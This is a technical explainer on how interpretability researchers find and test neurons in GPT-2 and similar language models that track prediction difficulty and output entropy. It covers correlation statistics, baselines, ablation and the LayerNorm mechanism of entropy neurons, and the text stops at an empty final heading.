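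Comparing firing rates means counting how often a neuron's activation exceeds a threshold on easy and on hard tokens. This works well for neurons that are either on or off, but it misses a neuron that is always on and whose activation doubles from 1 to 2 before hard tokens, because its firing rate is 100% in both groups. It also tends to miss neurons that rarely fire. If a neuron fires on 0.2% of hard tokens and 0.02% of easy ones, the difference is only 0.18 percentage points. Ranking by the ratio of the two rates would put this neuron near the top, but in a sample of 5,000 hard and 5,000 easy tokens, a tenfold ratio could come from just ten firings on hard tokens and one on easy tokens.

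The result also depends on how the groups were formed. Balogh found the exception neuron by comparing firing rates between tokens on which GPT-2 Small's last MLP behaves almost linearly and tokens on which it is far from linear. He didn't use the loss to form these groups. The next token is unusually easy to predict at the positions where the exception neuron fires most often, so a neuron for "difficult" processing isn't necessarily a neuron for hard tokens.

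Ranking neurons by how much the loss rises after ablation finds neurons that the model depends on, but their activity may be unrelated to how hard the next token is to predict. For example, a neuron that is essential for closing brackets could rank highly even though closing brackets are usually easy to predict. Averaging the rise over only infrequent tokens turns the method into a search for rare-token neurons.

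Ablation misses neurons that other neurons can replace. Gurnee and colleagues found many neurons that respond to nearly the same inputs, and removing just one of them may change little. Ablation would also miss the exception neuron, since Balogh found that setting it to zero changes perplexity by less than 0.1%. Opposite effects can also cancel. If ablating a neuron lowers the loss by 0.5 on one token and raises it by 0.5 on another, the average change is zero. Stolfo and colleagues avoid this by averaging the absolute change, which is 0.5 in this example.

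Ablating 36,864 neurons one at a time is also slow. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) estimates the effects from gradients instead. The method multiplies the change in each neuron's activation by the rate at which the output measure changes with that activation, and a single backward pass gives the rates for all neurons. On tests of subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons chosen this way were enough to reproduce the model's behaviour almost completely. But the method treats the divisor in each normalisation step as fixed. Entropy neurons work mainly by changing the final divisor, so the method would largely miss them.

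Some neurons can be found from the weights alone, without running the model on any text. Entropy neurons, for example, have output vectors that barely change the logits directly. This method identifies what a neuron could do, but not when it is active. Criteria that work for one model may also fail for another. Entropy neurons in GPT-2 have unusually long weight vectors, so Stolfo and colleagues used length as one of their criteria. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) found that entropy neurons in Llama-3-8B have shorter weight vectors than other neurons, and dropped that criterion. Length alone is a poor guide even in GPT-2. When Gurnee and colleagues examined the neurons with the longest weight vectors in a GPT-2 Medium model, most of them responded to the start of the text. The entropy neuron they studied ranked fifteenth by length, but it had the least varied direct effect on the logits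 of any neuron in the model.

Different methods sometimes find the same neurons. Stolfo and colleagues used weights to choose six entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small, including neuron 2123, which is Balogh's exception neuron. Three others, neurons 584, 2378 and 2910, are among the 20 that *Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) groups together as the "exception handler". The overlap suggests that these neurons are unusual, but it isn't evidence that they follow the loss, because neither selection used the loss.

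### How large a correlation luck can produce

Suppose that none of GPT-2 Small's 36,864 neurons has any relation to the loss, and that a researcher tests all of them on 10,000 independent tokens. Each neuron's measured correlation will vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√10,000, or 0.01. The most extreme of 36,864 draws from a normal distribution is typically about 4.2 standard deviations from zero, so the top neuron will have a correlation of about 0.04 in one direction or the other. With equal numbers of hard and easy tokens, the best AUROC by chance would be about 0.52. (Many neurons resemble one another, which lowers both figures slightly.)

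The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the accepted error rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false discovery at 5%, each neuron's p-value has to be below 0.05/36,864, or about 1.4 in a million. With 10,000 independent tokens, this requires a correlation of at least 0.048.

Tokens in running text are not independent, however. A difficult passage has many high losses close together, and a neuron that responds to its topic stays active throughout. When both quantities vary slowly like this, chance correlations become larger. Their variance grows by a factor of roughly

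1 + 2·Σ a_k·b_k, summed over distances k = 1, 2, 3, …

where a_k is the correlation between a neuron's activations k tokens apart and b_k is the same for the loss. If the product a_k·b_k is 0.2 for the first ten distances and zero beyond, the factor is 5. The 10,000 tokens then carry only as much information as 2,000 independent ones, and the largest correlation by chance rises from about 0.04 to 0.09.

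One way to allow for this is to resample or shuffle whole passages instead of single tokens. In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh calculated confidence intervals by drawing 500 sequences with replacement from his original 500, each 1,024 tokens long. He repeated this 10,000 times and measured how much the results varied. To see how large a correlation chance alone can produce, a researcher can pair the activations from each passage with the losses from a different one, rerun the whole search, and record the largest correlation. Repeating this many times gives a range of chance results while preserving the dependence between neighbouring tokens.

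The simplest way to guard against a lucky result is to test the winning neuron again on fresh text. If its correlation of 0.04 was pure luck, its correlation on another 10,000 independent tokens will fall between −0.02 and 0.02 about 95% of the time. If the researcher retests only the top 20 neurons, the Bonferroni threshold also drops from 0.048 to 0.030, because the second test involves fewer neurons. Even a neuron with a real relation to the loss will usually have a weaker correlation the second time, because luck probably helped it reach the top, so the correlation from the fresh text is the one to report.

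Chance correlations become negligible in large enough samples. With 512,000 independent tokens, the largest would be about 0.006. A correlation of 0.02 would then almost certainly be real, but it would account for only 0.04% of the variation in loss.

### What counts as firing

Comparing firing rates requires a rule for when a neuron fires. With the older ReLU function, which turns every negative input into zero, the natural rule is an output above zero. GELU outputs can be negative, so several rules are possible, and they give very different results. Gurnee and colleagues count a neuron as firing when its output is above zero. Balogh's first paper uses a threshold of 0.1, and *Darkness Visible* applies that threshold to the output's absolute value.

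| Input to GELU | Output | Above 0 | Above 0.1 | Absolute value above 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −0.004 | no | no | no |
| −0.75 | −0.17 | no | no | yes |
| −0.1 | −0.05 | no | no | no |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | yes | no | no |
| 1 | 0.84 | yes | yes | yes |

The absolute-value rule counts a neuron as firing in two separate ranges of input, between about −1.5 and −0.25 and above about 0.18. In the lower range the output is negative, so the neuron adds a little of its output vector with the sign reversed. This range can include a large share of tokens. If a neuron's inputs follow a normal distribution with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1, it fires on 16% of tokens when the rule is an output above zero, 12% when it is an output above 0.1, and 58% when it is an absolute output above 0.1.

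Balogh's figures for the exception neuron differ even more, though both of his papers use about half a million tokens of Wikipedia text. The neuron fires on 11.3% of tokens under the signed rule in the first paper and on 70.9% under the absolute-value rule in *Darkness Visible*. The extra 60% are presumably tokens on which its output is slightly negative. Neuron 2, one of the consensus neurons, changes much less, from 78.3% to 88.4%.

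Some figures in the two papers are hard to reconcile. *Darkness Visible* describes a large cluster of activations near 0.3. Negative GELU outputs never get that far from zero, and if the cluster were positive, the first paper's signed rule would have counted those tokens too. *Darkness Visible* also reports that 11.3% of tokens exceed 1.0, its threshold for strong firing, whereas the first paper gives 6.2% for the same threshold. A plot of the signed activations would resolve this. Until then, it is safer not to combine the two papers' firing rates.

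Negative values can still matter under a signed rule. Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*, selected neurons whose inputs to the activation function have a distribution far from a bell curve, then set only the negative inputs to zero. Perplexity doubled when they did this to 2% of the neurons in each layer of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and to 5% in Qwen3 8B. The same change to randomly chosen neurons did far less damage.

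Kong and colleagues compared changing 1% of neurons in this way with changing a much larger number of other neurons, enough to raise perplexity by the same amount. Only the change to the selected 1% caused large drops on tests of grammar. In Llama, the additional loss was concentrated on tokens such as determiners, auxiliary verbs and punctuation. These three models use SiLU, which resembles GELU but reaches slightly lower negative values, and they multiply its output by a second projection. The result therefore doesn't transfer directly to GPT-2, although Kong and colleagues saw similar structure in the negative inputs of Pythia 1.4B, which uses GELU.

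A neuron's input may be negative on both easy and hard tokens but differ between them. A search that counts only positive activations would miss such a neuron. Correlating the loss with the activation could also miss it, because GELU maps all negative inputs to outputs between −0.17 and 0, and a few large positive activations can easily dominate the correlation. Correlating the loss with the input to GELU as well as its output would reveal the neuron. The difference in input affects the rest of the model only through the neuron's output.

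## How to test such neurons against baselines

Suppose a search of GPT-2 Small finds a neuron whose activation correlates at 0.3 with the loss, and the result holds on new text. Whether 0.3 is impressive depends on how well simpler predictors do. Output entropy might reach 0.5, and a list of the tokens that tend to precede hard ones might reach 0.35. Simpler features might also predict the neuron's activation. If the last two words almost determine it, the neuron detects phrases that happen to come before hard tokens.

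Both comparisons need ordinary neurons as a reference, because many neurons correlate slightly with the loss and many depend heavily on the last few words. Researchers have made some of these measurements for ordinary neurons and for other kinds of signal, but no one seems to have published a set of these comparisons for a neuron chosen because it follows the loss.

### The highest correlation a neuron can reach

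Let a be a neuron's activation and m the expected loss in a given context, under the true probabilities of the next token. The actual loss L is m plus a deviation that depends on which token comes. This deviation averages zero in every context, so nothing computed from the context can correlate with it. Two results follow:

variance of L = variance of m + average variance of L within a context

correlation(a, L) = correlation(a, m) · √(variance of m / variance of L)

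The correlation between a and m can't exceed 1, so the square root is the upper limit. A neuron reaches this limit only if its activation increases linearly with m.

Suppose half the contexts in a text have a mean loss of 0.5 with a variance of 0.5, and the other half have a mean loss of 3.5 with a variance of 2.0. The overall mean is 2, and each group's mean is 1.5 away from it, so the variance of m, the mean loss in each context, is 2.25. The average variance within a context is 1.25, so the total variance is 3.5. The highest correlation a neuron could have with the loss is √(2.25/3.5), or about 0.80. A neuron with a correlation of 0.3 with the loss has a correlation of 0.37 with m. It accounts for 9% of all the variation in loss, but 14% of the part that any neuron could account for.

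The highest achievable AUROC can also be below 1. Suppose a model correctly predicts next-token probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 at half the positions and is correctly certain at the rest, and tokens with a loss above 1 nat count as hard. All the hard tokens are at the uncertain positions, but so are a third of the easy ones, and a neuron's activation can't separate the two before the token appears. At best, the neuron ranks a hard token above the other two thirds of easy tokens every time and above this third half the time, which gives an AUROC of 2/3 + 1/6, or about 0.83.

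Output entropy reaches this ceiling if the model's probabilities are right in every context, but nobody knows m for real text, so the practical benchmark is entropy's own correlation with surprisal. *Can Entropy Explain Successor Surprisal Effects in Reading?* (2018) found a correlation of 0.45 between a language model's entropy and the surprisal of the next word across a corpus of stories, which means entropy accounted for about 20% of the variation in surprisal. If the same held for GPT-2 Small, a neuron with a correlation of 0.3 would reach two-thirds of entropy's correlation, but entropy's correlation will differ between models and texts.

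*On the Effect of Anticipation on Reading Times* (2022) also found a strong rank correlation between entropy and surprisal. The correlation was weaker for Rényi entropy with α = 1/2, a variant that gives more weight to unlikely tokens. This is to be expected from the derivation, since only ordinary entropy is the expected loss.

### What each baseline rules out

A modest correlation is respectable when the highest achievable correlation is low, but many uninteresting neurons may have one too. Each of these baselines tests a different uninteresting explanation for the correlation.

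| Compare the neuron with | Explanation to rule out |
|---|---|
| Random neurons | Almost any neuron would do as well |
| Neurons with the same layer and firing rate | Its score comes from how often it fires or how late it sits in the model |
| A randomly rotated basis | Any mixture of the layer's neurons would do as well |
| An untrained network | The architecture and the text produce the correlation without any learning |
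| Current token and position | It detects certain tokens or places in a passage |
| Output entropy | It repeats what the model's output already shows |
| A probe on the whole layer | It is a small part of a signal spread over many neurons |

The result of a comparison with random neurons depends on which neurons are eligible. Gurnee and colleagues compared an entropy neuron in a GPT-2 Medium model with 20 random neurons from the last two layers. They excluded the tenth of neurons with the longest weight vectors and the tenth with the least varied effect on the logits. These are the two properties that make an entropy neuron unusual, so the comparison shows that the entropy neuron differs from typical neurons, but not that it differs from other neurons with long weight vectors.

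A stricter test compares a neuron only with others that match its layer and firing rate. Ranking by correlation favours neurons that are active on about half of tokens, so a neuron that fires on 50% of tokens should be compared with others in its layer that fire on, say, 40% to 60%. If 20 out of 200 such neurons correlate with the loss more strongly, the neuron may still be in the top 1% of the whole model, but its layer and firing rate explain much of that rank.

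A further baseline tests whether neurons are better units for dividing up a layer's activity than arbitrary mixtures of them. Gurnee and colleagues made such mixtures by multiplying a layer's activations by a matrix of random numbers, which is roughly a random rotation. Each resulting unit is a weighted sum of all the neurons in the layer. For each neuron in one model, they measured its correlation with the most similar neuron in a model trained from another seed, then subtracted its highest correlation with any rotated unit. The difference exceeded 0.5 for only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (1.3%) in a GPT-2 Medium model and for 4.16% of neurons in a GPT-2 Small model. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, applied the same baseline to five GPT-2 Small models during training. The share rose from 4.7% when training was a quarter complete to 5.7% when it was three-quarters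 complete.

Both studies correlated neurons with other neurons, but the rotation baseline also works for correlations with the loss. In a layer of 3,072 uncorrelated neurons with equal variance, a rotation redistributes the squared correlations with the loss without changing their sum. If one neuron has a correlation of 0.6 and the rest have none, a typical rotated unit has a correlation of about 0.6/√3072, or 0.01, and the best one reaches about 0.04, far below the original neuron. If the same total squared correlation is spread evenly over the layer, every neuron has a correlation of about 0.01 and none beats the best rotated unit. Real neurons are correlated and differ in variance, so a researcher has to scale them to equal variance and measure the rotated correlations directly.

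An untrained network shows how much of a result comes from the architecture and the text. In a single-author preprint, *Calibrated concept profiles*, Wilam (2026) studied how neurons in the code model OpenCoder-1.5B respond to elements of Python. Wilam trained linear probes to distinguish, for example, "for" at the start of a loop from "for" inside a comment. On the MLP neurons of an untrained copy, the probes had a median accuracy of 80%, compared with 50% for guessing. Random weights preserve a good deal of information about the input that a probe can use.

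An untrained-network baseline for loss should correlate the untrained network's activations with the trained model's losses. An untrained GPT-2 gives nearly equal probability to all 50,257 tokens, so its own loss is close to 10.8 nats everywhere, with almost no variation to correlate with.

For the token baseline, the researcher computes the average loss on the token that follows each token type in one set of documents, then uses those averages to predict the loss in another set. These averages differ from the average loss on the token type itself. Adding the position in the passage, and perhaps the previous token, makes the baseline harder to beat. Frequency needs a separate control, and Balogh reports that the consensus neurons' link with the model's confidence remains after controlling for it.

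Wilam's results suggest that the control for token and position should be fairly fine-grained. He measured each neuron's ordinary mean and spread separately for each of the 20 combinations of four token classes and five parts of the prompt. When he used fewer combinations, the sets of neurons he identified had a median overlap of only 73% to 87% with the original sets.

### What the neuron adds to output entropy

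Entropy is the most demanding of the simple predictors. Let r_aL, r_aH and r_HL be the correlations between activation and loss, activation and entropy, and entropy and loss. Adding the neuron to a straight-line prediction from entropy raises the share of variation in loss that the prediction accounts for by

gain = (r_aL − r_aH·r_HL)² / (1 − r_aH²)

Suppose entropy has a correlation of 0.6 with the loss, so it accounts for 36% of the loss's variation. A neuron has a correlation of 0.3 with the loss and 0.5 with entropy. Since 0.5 × 0.6 is 0.3, adding the neuron to entropy accounts for no more of the variation, and the neuron is a noisier version of entropy. If the neuron's correlation with entropy were only 0.2, adding it would account for another 0.18²/0.96, or 3.4 percentage points. Both neurons would rank the same by correlation with the loss.

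If a model's probabilities are right in every context, its entropy equals the expected loss m. The ceiling formula then gives r_aL = r_aH·r_HL, so the gain is zero for every neuron. Any reliable gain therefore means that this model's entropy differs from its expected loss in some contexts.

A neuron can slightly improve a straight-line prediction of loss from entropy without adding information. This happens if the model is overconfident mainly at low entropy, which makes the relation between entropy and loss curved, and the neuron follows entropy along a similar curve. Dividing entropy into 20 bins and using the average loss in each bin as the baseline removes this problem. It also helps to add the top token's probability, the logit gap and varentropy to the baseline. If the neuron no longer improves the prediction once these are included, it is tracking a feature of the output other than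 entropy.

*Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models* tests whether a geometric measure predicts entropy beyond what a token's overall probability (its probability regardless of context) predicts. It compares two regressions on held-out data in each of ten splits, one using the overall probability alone and the other using both predictors. The same method could test whether a neuron's activation predicts the loss beyond what entropy predicts, keeping whole documents together when splitting the data.

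### How well simpler things predict the neuron

Gurnee and colleagues used several hundred yes-or-no labels to explain neurons, such as whether a token contains a digit. For each label, they calculated how much of the variance in a neuron's activation disappears once the label is known:

reduction = 1 − [(1 − β)·variance(a | no) + β·variance(a | yes)] / variance(a)

where β is the share of tokens with the label. Suppose 5% of tokens follow a comma. A neuron's activation averages 2 on those tokens and 0 on the others, with a variance of 0.1 in each group. Its total variance is 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.95 × 2², or 0.29, so the label removes 66% of it. If such a neuron correlates with the loss, the likely reason is that words after commas are hard to predict.

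In GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers, neurons that respond to one particular token were mostly in the first two layers. Neurons that depend on the previous token were most common in layers 4 to 6. These neurons all recur across training seeds. Such neurons tend to be easier to interpret, so ordinary neurons probably score lower on the same labels.

*TopK Language Models* (2025) replaces the separate labels with one number per neuron. It adds up the neuron's activation on each token type, divides by the total to get shares, and takes the entropy of those shares. A low value means that a few token types account for most of the activation. As defined, the measure also depends on token frequency, because it divides each sum by the length of the corpus rather than by the token's count. In a text that is 90% one token and 10% another, a neuron with an activation of 1 everywhere gets a value of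 0.33, below the two-token maximum of 0.69, even though it isn't selective. The measure also requires non-negative activations, so it needs some adjustment for GELU neurons.

In later layers, the last few words generally don't explain the activations of even ordinary neurons. *ADAG* (2026) took 128 random neurons from each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, found the 20 places in 1,000 web documents where each was most active, and traced those activations back to the input. The eight preceding tokens explained the activations well only in the first three layers. This method covers only a neuron's strongest activations, and its ordinary variation could depend more on nearby words. Even so, a late-layer neuron that follows the loss isn't unusual just because short word sequences can't predict its activity.

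Comparing how well a linear probe predicts difficulty neurons and matched neurons is informative when the probe reads the residual stream one or more layers before the neurons' own layer, because the attention and MLP blocks in between have yet to add their output. Just before the MLP, a linear probe on the normalised residual stream can predict the input to GELU perfectly for every neuron, because that input is a linear function of the stream. If a linear probe three layers back accounts for 80% of the variation in a difficulty neuron and 40% in matched neurons, the difficulty signal was probably already in the residual stream and the neuron mostly picks it up.

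To check how much of a neuron's correlation with the loss comes from the identity of the current token, a researcher can subtract each token type's average activation from the neuron's activation and correlate what remains with the loss. If the correlation falls from 0.3 to 0.05, most of the original correlation came from the current token's identity.

### Signals spread over many neurons

If the best neuron in a layer has a correlation of 0.3 with the loss on fresh text, and a linear probe on all 3,072 neurons in that layer has a correlation of 0.5, the neuron accounts for 9% of the variation in the loss and the probe for 25%. The probe should be scored on text that wasn't used to fit it, because with 3,072 weights and 10,000 independent tokens, it would reach a correlation of about 0.55 on its training data even if the losses were pure noise.

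*Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) warns that a powerful probe can memorise quirks of the data and learn a mapping that the language model doesn't compute. A high score then shows what the probe can compute from the activations. A linear probe is therefore the better choice for comparison with single neurons.

The ordered curves that G. and Lindsey found in the residual stream of Llama-3.1-70B are spread-out signals of this kind. They tested past surprise, output entropy, and six other quantities, including the entropy one step further ahead, the surprise one token further back, and running averages over the text. All eight formed curves in the base model on web text, and in the instruction-tuned model on both the same web text and its own chat replies.

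On web text, the curves of the base and instruction-tuned models pointed in similar directions. At layer 21, the cosine similarity between matching averages was 0.33 to 0.74 for seven of the eight quantities (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions). It was 0.07 for the eighth, the entropy of the prediction made before the token just read. When the instruction-tuned model processed its own replies, the similarity to the base model was negative for all eight quantities, from −0.06 to −0.38. The directions also changed when the researchers kept the model and chat format fixed and only replaced its replies with another model's.

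This matters for single neurons because a neuron's weights fix the directions it reads from the residual stream. A neuron that tracks entropy on web text could stop tracking it on the model's own replies, or the correlation could even change sign. A test on Wikipedia alone would miss that. However, the curves don't show how closely anything tracks entropy at a single token, because averaging over many tokens removes the scatter and can produce an orderly curve from a weak correlation.

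G. and Lindsey's intervention results are another reason for caution. When they pushed activations in layers 4 to 20 towards points covering 0.93 nats of the entropy curve, the output entropy moved by only 0.04 nats in chats and 0.06 on web text. When they pushed activations along the surprise curve, the output entropy changed by about as much as the distance moved. The gap is large, though the two tests weren't quite equivalent, since the surprise intervention covered layers 0 to 39 and used a different strength.

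The curvature study examined a signal that doesn't belong to any neuron. Its researchers treated the residual stream at successive positions as a path and measured how sharply it bends. With x_k for the residual stream at position k in some layer, the step and the angle between steps are

v_k = x_{k+1} − x_k

c_k = arccos[ v_k·v_{k+1} / (|v_k|·|v_{k+1}|) ]

The angle between two consecutive steps in the residual stream's path is 0 degrees if the path continues straight and 90 degrees if it makes a right-angled turn. Researchers averaged the three most recent angles to predict the entropy of the next token in GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B, using story passages and short sentences. The correlation was positive and peaked at about 0.15 in the middle layers, where the paths were straightest. This explains only about 2% of the variation in entropy, but the length of the residual stream vector and the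 size of the steps were worse predictors at those layers.

They also followed the relation between curvature and entropy through Pythia's training. It was weak for the first 0.07% of training and rose sharply around 0.7%. This is a version of the untrained-network baseline, but they compared each checkpoint's curvature with the same checkpoint's entropy, so both quantities changed at once.

The researchers made 300 small random changes to the residual stream at each position and checked whether changes that increased the bend also increased entropy. They found no reliable relation for changes in random directions or along the directions in which activations vary most across the dataset. A relation appeared only for changes along the text's recent path, and it was strongest in the plane of the last two steps. The relation reversed in Pythia's late layers, but the changes there also scrambled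 the ranking of the predicted tokens, so the reversal is hard to interpret.

Finally, they trained small GPT-2 models with a penalty on curvature in layers 7 and 8. Entropy fell slightly on all three test datasets, with little change in validation loss. Rewarding curvature instead raised entropy on two of the three. These tests used only sentences whose curvature had changed as intended in both kinds of model, so the average effect over all text could be smaller.

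This measure of curvature spans five positions, so an MLP neuron can reflect it only if attention has already brought in information from the earlier ones. Curvature is therefore a difficulty signal that a search over neurons could miss. It also provides a modest benchmark, since a neuron whose correlation with entropy is below 0.15 does no better than curvature, which is a crude summary of the path's shape.

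### Removing named neurons and random ones

Ablation needs baselines as much as correlation does. Nandan and colleagues zeroed the neurons that recur across GPT-2 Small models and found a large change in the predictions. They report only a minimal change from removing all the other neurons. Taken literally, this means that about 94% of GPT-2 Small's neurons together have little effect on its predictions, which is hard to believe. A comparison between sets of equal size would be easier to interpret.

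For each Python construct, Wilam measured how much more each of OpenCoder's 147,456 neurons responds to the construct than to the same word in another role. The 5% with the largest difference, 7,373 neurons, formed the construct's named set. For the sixteen constructs with positions where the grammar fixes the next token, he set the named neurons to zero and measured the rise in loss at those positions. He then did the same with 200 random sets of 7,373 neurons.

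| Training tokens | Median extra loss over the random average | Constructs above the random average |
|---|---|---|
| 4.19 billion | 0.06 nats | 12 of 16 |
| 83.9 billion | 0.25 nats | 14 of 16 |
| 2,034 billion | 0.40 nats | 14 of 16 |

The largest effect was for "try" statements, where the normal loss was 0.088. Removing the named set raised the loss by 5.95 nats more than removing a random set did.

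Wilam doesn't express these effects in standard deviations of the random results, because their distribution has a long tail. A few random sets include neurons the model depends on heavily, and these sets raise the loss far more than the others. The measured spread keeps growing as he draws more sets. Suppose 199 random sets each raise the loss by 0.01 nats and one raises it by 4. The mean is 0.03 and the standard deviation is 0.28. A named set that raises the loss by 0.30 beats 199 of the 200 random sets, but the one outlier inflates the standard deviation so much that the named set is less than one standard deviation above the mean.

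Ranks avoid this problem but require many draws. Wilam also compared each of the 16 named sets with 320 random sets. At the last checkpoint, 8 of the named sets did more damage than every random set, and all 8 remained significant after a correction for 16 tests. The smallest p-value possible with 320 random sets is 1/321, or 0.00312, just below the correction's first threshold of 0.05/16. With 200 random sets, no named set could have been significant after the correction.

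Random sets with as many neurons as the named sets can still differ from them in other ways. Wilam's named neurons are concentrated among those that respond to many constructs, so they may matter more to the model in general. Ablation also has a larger effect on neurons with large activations. When he stopped adjusting for token class and position, the named sets included more neurons whose activations are large only because of where they were measured, and the median extra loss at the last checkpoint rose from 0.40 to 0.73 nats. Random sets matched to the named sets by layer and typical activation size would be a stricter control.

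To test a single neuron in GPT-2 Small's last layer, a researcher can ablate all 3,072 neurons in the layer one at a time instead of sampling. They can then see where the candidate ranks, both in the whole layer and among neurons with similar firing rates and output sizes.

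## How to test whether a neuron changes the model's confidence

Ablating a last-layer neuron can change the loss either because the neuron raised the probability of particular tokens or because it made the whole prediction more or less confident. To tell which, a researcher has to check the output entropy and the ranking of the tokens as well as the loss, and then trace how the neuron's output reaches the logits. Entropy neurons act mainly through the final LayerNorm, while token frequency neurons act on the logits directly.

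### How researchers found entropy neurons

Katz and Belinkov noticed in 2023 that some GPT-2 neurons have long output vectors that barely interact with the unembedding, and speculated that these neurons add a constant bias to the residual stream. Gurnee and colleagues independently found such neurons in a replication of GPT-2 Medium. Because the model was trained with weight decay, which penalises large weights, they expected a neuron with long weight vectors to be useful enough to justify the penalty. But neuron 945 in the last layer hardly changed the logits relative to one another.

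Researchers fixed the neuron's activation at a series of values and ran the model at each one. As the activation rose, the final LayerNorm's divisor and the output entropy both rose steeply, while the rank of the true next token stayed mostly the same. Neuron 2882, one layer earlier, writes in almost the opposite direction (cosine similarity −0.886), and raising its activation lowered both the divisor and the entropy. The loss could rise or fall, depending on whether the model was initially overconfident or underconfident.

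Gurnee and colleagues set the neuron's activations themselves, so the experiment shows what the neuron can do but not when the model activates it. They acknowledge that the model may not use the neuron as a general signal of uncertainty, and they saw cases where raising its activation lowered the entropy.

### From a longer residual stream to smaller logits

Stolfo and colleagues explained the mechanism in 2024. Let x be GPT-2 Small's final residual stream after LayerNorm has subtracted the mean. Leaving out a tiny constant, the divisor and the logits are

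σ(x) = |x| / √768

logits = W·x/σ(x) + b

where W is the unembedding with LayerNorm's learned scale multiplied in, and b is a constant that comes from LayerNorm's learned shift. A neuron with activation a and output vector w adds a·w to x. If W·w is close to zero, W·x stays almost the same while σ(x) grows, so everything in the logits except b shrinks by the same factor.

Suppose x has length 5 and lies entirely in directions that the unembedding reads. An entropy neuron adds a vector of length 8.66 at a right angle to it, in a direction the unembedding ignores. The new length is √(25 + 75), or 10, so the divisor doubles. Ignoring b, logits of (4, 2, 0) become (2, 1, 0):

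| Logits | Probabilities of A, B, C | Losses if A, B or C follows | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, 0 | 0.87, 0.12, 0.02 | 0.14, 2.14, 4.14 | 0.44 |
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 0.41, 1.41, 2.41 | 0.83 |

Token A is still the most likely. Compared with the sharper prediction, the flatter one has a loss 0.26 higher if A follows and 1.74 lower if C does. In a context where only A or C can follow, the flatter prediction therefore has the lower expected loss when C's true probability exceeds 13%. The sharper prediction gave C less than 2%, so flattening reduces expected loss here only if the model was badly overconfident.

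The effect also depends on what the residual stream already contains. If x had a component of −8.66 in the ignored direction, adding 8.66 would cancel it, so the length would fall from 10 to 5 and the logits would double. Two neurons that write in opposite directions can therefore have opposite effects on entropy. This cancellation might also explain why raising the activation of Gurnee and colleagues' neuron sometimes lowered the entropy, though they didn't test this.

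In GPT-2, the constant b doesn't shrink as the divisor grows, so a large enough increase in the divisor could change which token has the highest logit. Llama's RMSNorm has no such constant, so all its logits shrink by the same factor.

In GPT-2 Small, about a dozen directions in the residual stream have almost no effect on the logits. This is surprising because the unembedding matrix maps 768 numbers to 50,257 and could preserve every direction. Stolfo and colleagues found these directions with a singular value decomposition, which finds a set of perpendicular directions and gives each a singular value for how strongly the matrix amplifies it. The singular values drop sharply to near zero around the 755th, and they call the directions after the drop the effective null space.

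They had selected six entropy neurons by their long output vectors and by the variance, across the vocabulary, of the cosine similarity between w and each token's unembedding vector. A low variance means that the neuron moves all the logits by similar amounts. All six write almost exclusively into the null space. This suggests a simpler measure:

ρ = (length of the part of w in the null space) / (length of w)

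With a null space of 12 directions, a random vector would have a ρ of about √(12/768), or 0.125. A neuron that writes only into the null space has a ρ of 1.

The null space may result partly from dropout, which sets random activations to zero during training. Stolfo and colleagues compared the unembeddings of two versions of Pythia-160M that differ only in whether training used dropout on the residual stream. The version with dropout generally had lower singular values, and the gap was largest for about the ten smallest. They suspect that dropout encourages entropy neurons, but they compared only one pair of models, and only the unembeddings.

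### Ablation with the divisor free and frozen

If an entropy neuron works through the divisor, ablating it should have little effect when the divisor stays at its original value. Stolfo and colleagues replaced a neuron's activation a with its average ā, which gives a new residual stream

x′ = x + (ā − a)·w

They then measured the change in loss twice:

total effect = average of |loss from W·x′/σ(x′) + b − original loss|

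direct effect = average of |loss from W·x′/σ(x) + b − original loss|

The second formula differs only in keeping the old divisor, σ(x). The share of the effect that goes through normalisation is 1 − direct/total. In the example above, suppose the neuron's average activation is zero. If the divisor is allowed to change, ablating the neuron restores the logits to (4, 2, 0), and the loss on A falls from 0.41 to 0.14. If the divisor is held fixed, the logits stay at (2, 1, 0) and the loss doesn't change, so 100% of the effect goes through normalisation.

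The formula's result can fall outside the range 0 to 1 because the two routes can oppose each other. If a neuron raises the loss by 0.3 directly and lowers it by 0.2 through the divisor, the total effect is an increase of 0.1, and the formula gives −0.2/0.1 = −2.

In GPT-2 Small, the total and direct effects of 100 randomly chosen last-layer neurons did not differ significantly. For the six entropy neurons the difference was substantial, and for some the direct effect was only a small fraction of the total. About 80% of the effect of entropy neurons went through normalisation in GPT-2 Small, Phi-2 and LLaMA2 7B, but only 30% to 40% did in Pythia 410M, Pythia 1B and Gemma 2B. In those last three models, the neurons therefore change the loss largely by changing the logits directly, as ordinary neurons do. The samples were smaller for the larger models, with 7,680 tokens for LLaMA2 7B and Gemma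 2B compared with 25,600 for GPT-2 Small.

A gap between free and frozen ablation isn't enough to identify an entropy neuron when the component is large. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) measured how much each attention head in GPT-2 Small contributes to the logit of the correct next token. Freezing the divisor gave estimates that were off by 49% of the average effect. A whole head can noticeably change the length of the residual stream whatever its function, so the comparison with random neurons of similar output size is essential.

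*Context Copying Modulation* extended the ablations to Llama-3-8B and Phi-1.5, using prompts containing a statement that conflicts with what the model learned in training. The researchers removed all of a model's entropy neurons at once and checked whether its answer now came from the prompt, from its training or from neither. They repeated this with 100 random sets of the same number of neurons. In Phi-1.5, removing the entropy neurons changed the source of the answer about as much as the most disruptive 1% of random sets, and mostly shifted answers towards copying from the prompt. The effects were small, with transition scores of 2.5% in Phi-1.5, 6.2% in Llama-3-8B, 3.3% in GPT-2 and 2% in Pythia-1.4B.

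Shrinking all the logits in proportion can't change which one is largest. If ablating entropy neurons changes the top answer of Llama-3-8B, which uses RMSNorm, the neurons must also have some direct effect on the logits. That result would qualify the idea that entropy neurons don't affect the top token.

### GPT-2 without the divisor

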